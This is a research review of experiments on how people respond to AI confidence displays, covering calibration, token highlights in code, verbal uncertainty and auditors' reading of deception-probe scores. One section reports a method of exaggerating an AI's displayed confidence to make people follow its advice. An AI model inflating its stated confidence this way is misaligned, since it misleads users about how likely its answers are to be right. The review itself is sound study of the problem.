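In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers, who saw a model's estimate of how likely a borrower was to repay and could then revise their decision. Each person saw 20 cases and learned the outcome after each one. Different groups saw the original probabilities, calibrated probabilities, or one of these two with the correction applied. A control group saw corrected probabilities paired with random outcomes.

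Calibration alone barely changed how closely people's decisions followed the predictions. Adding the correction significantly increased the correlation between decisions and predictions in both experiments. Stated trust did not differ significantly between any of the versions with real outcomes, so a questionnaire about trust would not have detected the change in behaviour.

The calibration result is weaker than it sounds because the original models were only mildly miscalibrated. Calibration reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 9 percentage points to 1 for rain, and from 6 to 1 for loans. People could hardly have noticed such a difference in 20 cases. Calibrating a badly overconfident model might give a different result.

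The correction's benefit is also uncertain. Nizri and colleagues measured how closely people's decisions agreed with the predictions, not whether the decisions were better. The corrected figures are more spread out, which can raise a correlation even if people respond to each figure exactly as before. The correction deliberately introduces false precision to influence behaviour, so a reader who takes the corrected figures literally will think a prediction has a 1 in 500 chance of being wrong when the chance is 1 in 10.

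### Better-placed trust without better decisions

An earlier experiment shows why people can respond sensibly to a model's displayed confidence and still gain nothing from it. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After making a prediction, participants could keep it or switch to the model's prediction. Half of them also saw a message that the model was correct "N times out of 10" on similar people.

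Without the message, participants switched about equally often regardless of the model's confidence. With the message, they switched much more often when confidence was above 80%. The message therefore made their trust better calibrated, but it didn't make their final predictions more accurate.

The likely reason is that the same cases were hard for both people and the model. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate than they were at every level of confidence. Suppose the model is right in 55% of its least confident cases and a person is right in 52% of them. The person is correct to doubt the model there, but loses accuracy by overruling it. In the high-confidence cases, the two usually agreed already, so switching could do little to improve accuracy. Some participants also knew a person's marital status, which the model didn't have,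 but this made no significant difference to how often they switched.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured both parts of appropriate reliance directly. They gave 80 people ten logic questions from a law school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that six of the ten answers were right. Each group of 20 saw the answers in a different form:

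| What people saw | Accepted the AI's right answers | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The probabilities made people somewhat better at catching wrong answers but less willing to accept right ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The AI alone scored 60%, and only the group that saw its explanations did better.

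In a similar study with visual puzzles, the displays ranked differently. People who saw probabilities had the highest accuracy, 60.5%, and those who saw a language model's explanations recovered from only 16.2% of its errors. But the differences between the forms of support were not statistically significant, and the AI's answers came from different models in different groups. These results don't establish which display is best for which task.

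The puzzle study suggests that people didn't use all the useful information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the participants' answers. It took the AI's answer when the gap between its two highest probabilities was large, and otherwise kept the person's own. The rule would have been right 69.5% of the time, 9 percentage points more than the participants were. The researchers devised the rule after the experiment, so the gain might be smaller with a new group.

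### How overconfident advice can help

If people often ignore good advice, making the advice look more certain can improve their decisions. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) demonstrated this with four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and estimating incomes. People answered each question, saw advice with a confidence level, and could then revise their answer. In the first round of data collection, they changed their answer only about half the time.

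The researchers used these data to train a model of how people respond to advice, then searched for the confidence levels that would lead to the best final answers. These were higher than the calibrated levels. In new experiments, advice with exaggerated confidence improved accuracy in nearly all the tasks. Among British participants, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

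Simple arithmetic explains how this can happen. Suppose a person follows advice in a fraction f of cases, regardless of whether it is right. If the advice has accuracy a and the person alone has accuracy h, then

final accuracy = f × a + (1 − f) × h

For paintings, the advice was right about 90% of the time and people alone about 64%. Following the advice in half the cases gives 77% accuracy, and following it in 70% gives 82%. If the advice were only 60% accurate, the same increase in how often people follow it would lower final accuracy from 62% to 61%. Exaggerating confidence therefore helps when the advice is more accurate than the reader and the reader uses it too little, but it doesn't help the reader tell good advice from bad.

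The drawback is that the displayed figure can no longer be read as a probability. The researchers' method multiplies the log odds of the confidence by one constant and adds another. If both constants are 1, an answer with barely more than a 50% chance of being right appears as 73%, and an 80% answer appears as 92%. A reader who gains from acting only when the chance is above 90% will act on that 92% and lose on average, because the true chance is 80%.

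Exaggeration may also stop working once people get feedback. Participants in this study never learned which of their answers were right, so they had no reason to become suspicious. In the dots experiment, people who got feedback learned to discount an overconfident AI within 50 rounds. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it is unsuitable for practical use. They also used the average answers of earlier participants in place of an AI, and did not test experts.

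### Highlighting unlikely code

Some displays mark each token by its probability instead of giving one figure for a whole answer. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested whether such marks help programmers find mistakes. Thirty programmers each corrected three short programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, spending up to ten minutes on each program. One program had no highlights. Another had highlights on tokens that Codex had given a probability below about 69%. The third had highlights on tokens that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed when correcting the same code. Both kinds of highlight covered nearly the same total amount of text.

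| Measure | No highlights | Low token probability | Likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers left unchanged | none highlighted | 74% | 35% |
| The same tokens left unchanged by programmers without highlights | none highlighted | 77% | 54% |
| Usefulness of the highlights, from 1 to 7 | not rated | 2.9 | 3.9 |

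Highlighting by token probability gave no measurable benefit over a plain display. Programmers were significantly faster with the edit highlights than with the probability highlights, though the differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

Token probability failed here because it measures how many ways the text could continue, not whether the code works. If three names for a variable are equally good, each might get a probability of about 33%, and the display marks a good name as doubtful. A wrong token can have a high probability if the mistake is common. In one of the programs, the only serious error was an extra "0". The edit highlights marked only that character, while the probability highlights marked correct words such as "class" and "return". The display showed the probabilities correctly, so a better colour scale would not have fixed this false prominence.

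The edit highlights came from people who had already corrected those exact programs, whereas a real tool would have to predict edits to new code. The experiment therefore shows that programmers can use highlights that mark the right quantity, but not that anyone can yet compute that quantity reliably. Even good highlights may encourage people to stop looking. Deleting the extra "0" passed every test but left a rarer error, and the programmers who made this incomplete fix submitted it sooner with the edit highlights than without them. Each group had only two or three such programmers, so this difference is only suggestive.

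### When readers see only words

Most people who use a language model never see its probabilities, so they judge its confidence from its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and were mostly too high for the multiple-choice questions.

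Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at recognising errors. Wording also had a strong effect. People's estimates of how likely an answer was to be correct were lowest when the explanation began with "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure", and highest with "I am sure". Among only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

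Participants' own answers in the multiple-choice experiments did not improve. When they rejected the model's answer, their replacement was right 33% of the time, while the rejected answer was right 39% of the time. As in the income experiment, recognising a doubtful answer did little to help people who had no better one. It could still help an overseer who can pass the case to an expert or run another check.

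Words also mean different things to different readers. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked bilingual people whether they would rely on a model's answer to a hard geography question or look it up. The same people were more likely to ignore expressions of uncertainty in Japanese than in English. A developer who replaces 70% with a phrase like "I think it is" therefore can't assume the phrase will prompt the same caution in every language.

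### Decimal places and probe scores

None of these experiments tested whether extra digits cause false precision. Researchers would have to show different groups the same confidence in different forms, such as 97%, 97.31% or "very likely", and compare what people believed and did. The closest evidence comes from Vasconcelos and colleagues, who interviewed programmers after their coding tasks and found that they strongly preferred shading to exact probabilities. That preference doesn't show whether the exact figures misled them.

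Rounding can also make a model look more certain. Zhang and colleagues rounded the model's confidence to a whole number out of 10, so a confidence of 97% would have produced the message that the model was correct 10 times out of 10.

The experiments also leave open how people read probe scores. Participants saw an AI's confidence in its own answer, never a score such as 0.97 for deception. Auditors might read that score as a 97% chance of deception, or they might allow for how rare deception is. The dots experiment suggests that people can learn what an unfamiliar scale means if they see enough cases with known outcomes, but such cases are hard to obtain for deception in real use.

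A useful experiment would measure how much two displays mislead auditors. All the auditors would see the same replies, with either the raw probe score or a statement such as "higher than 99% of ordinary replies". Researchers would tell them how common deception is, ask how many of the flagged replies they expect to be deceptive, and compare their estimates with the true number.
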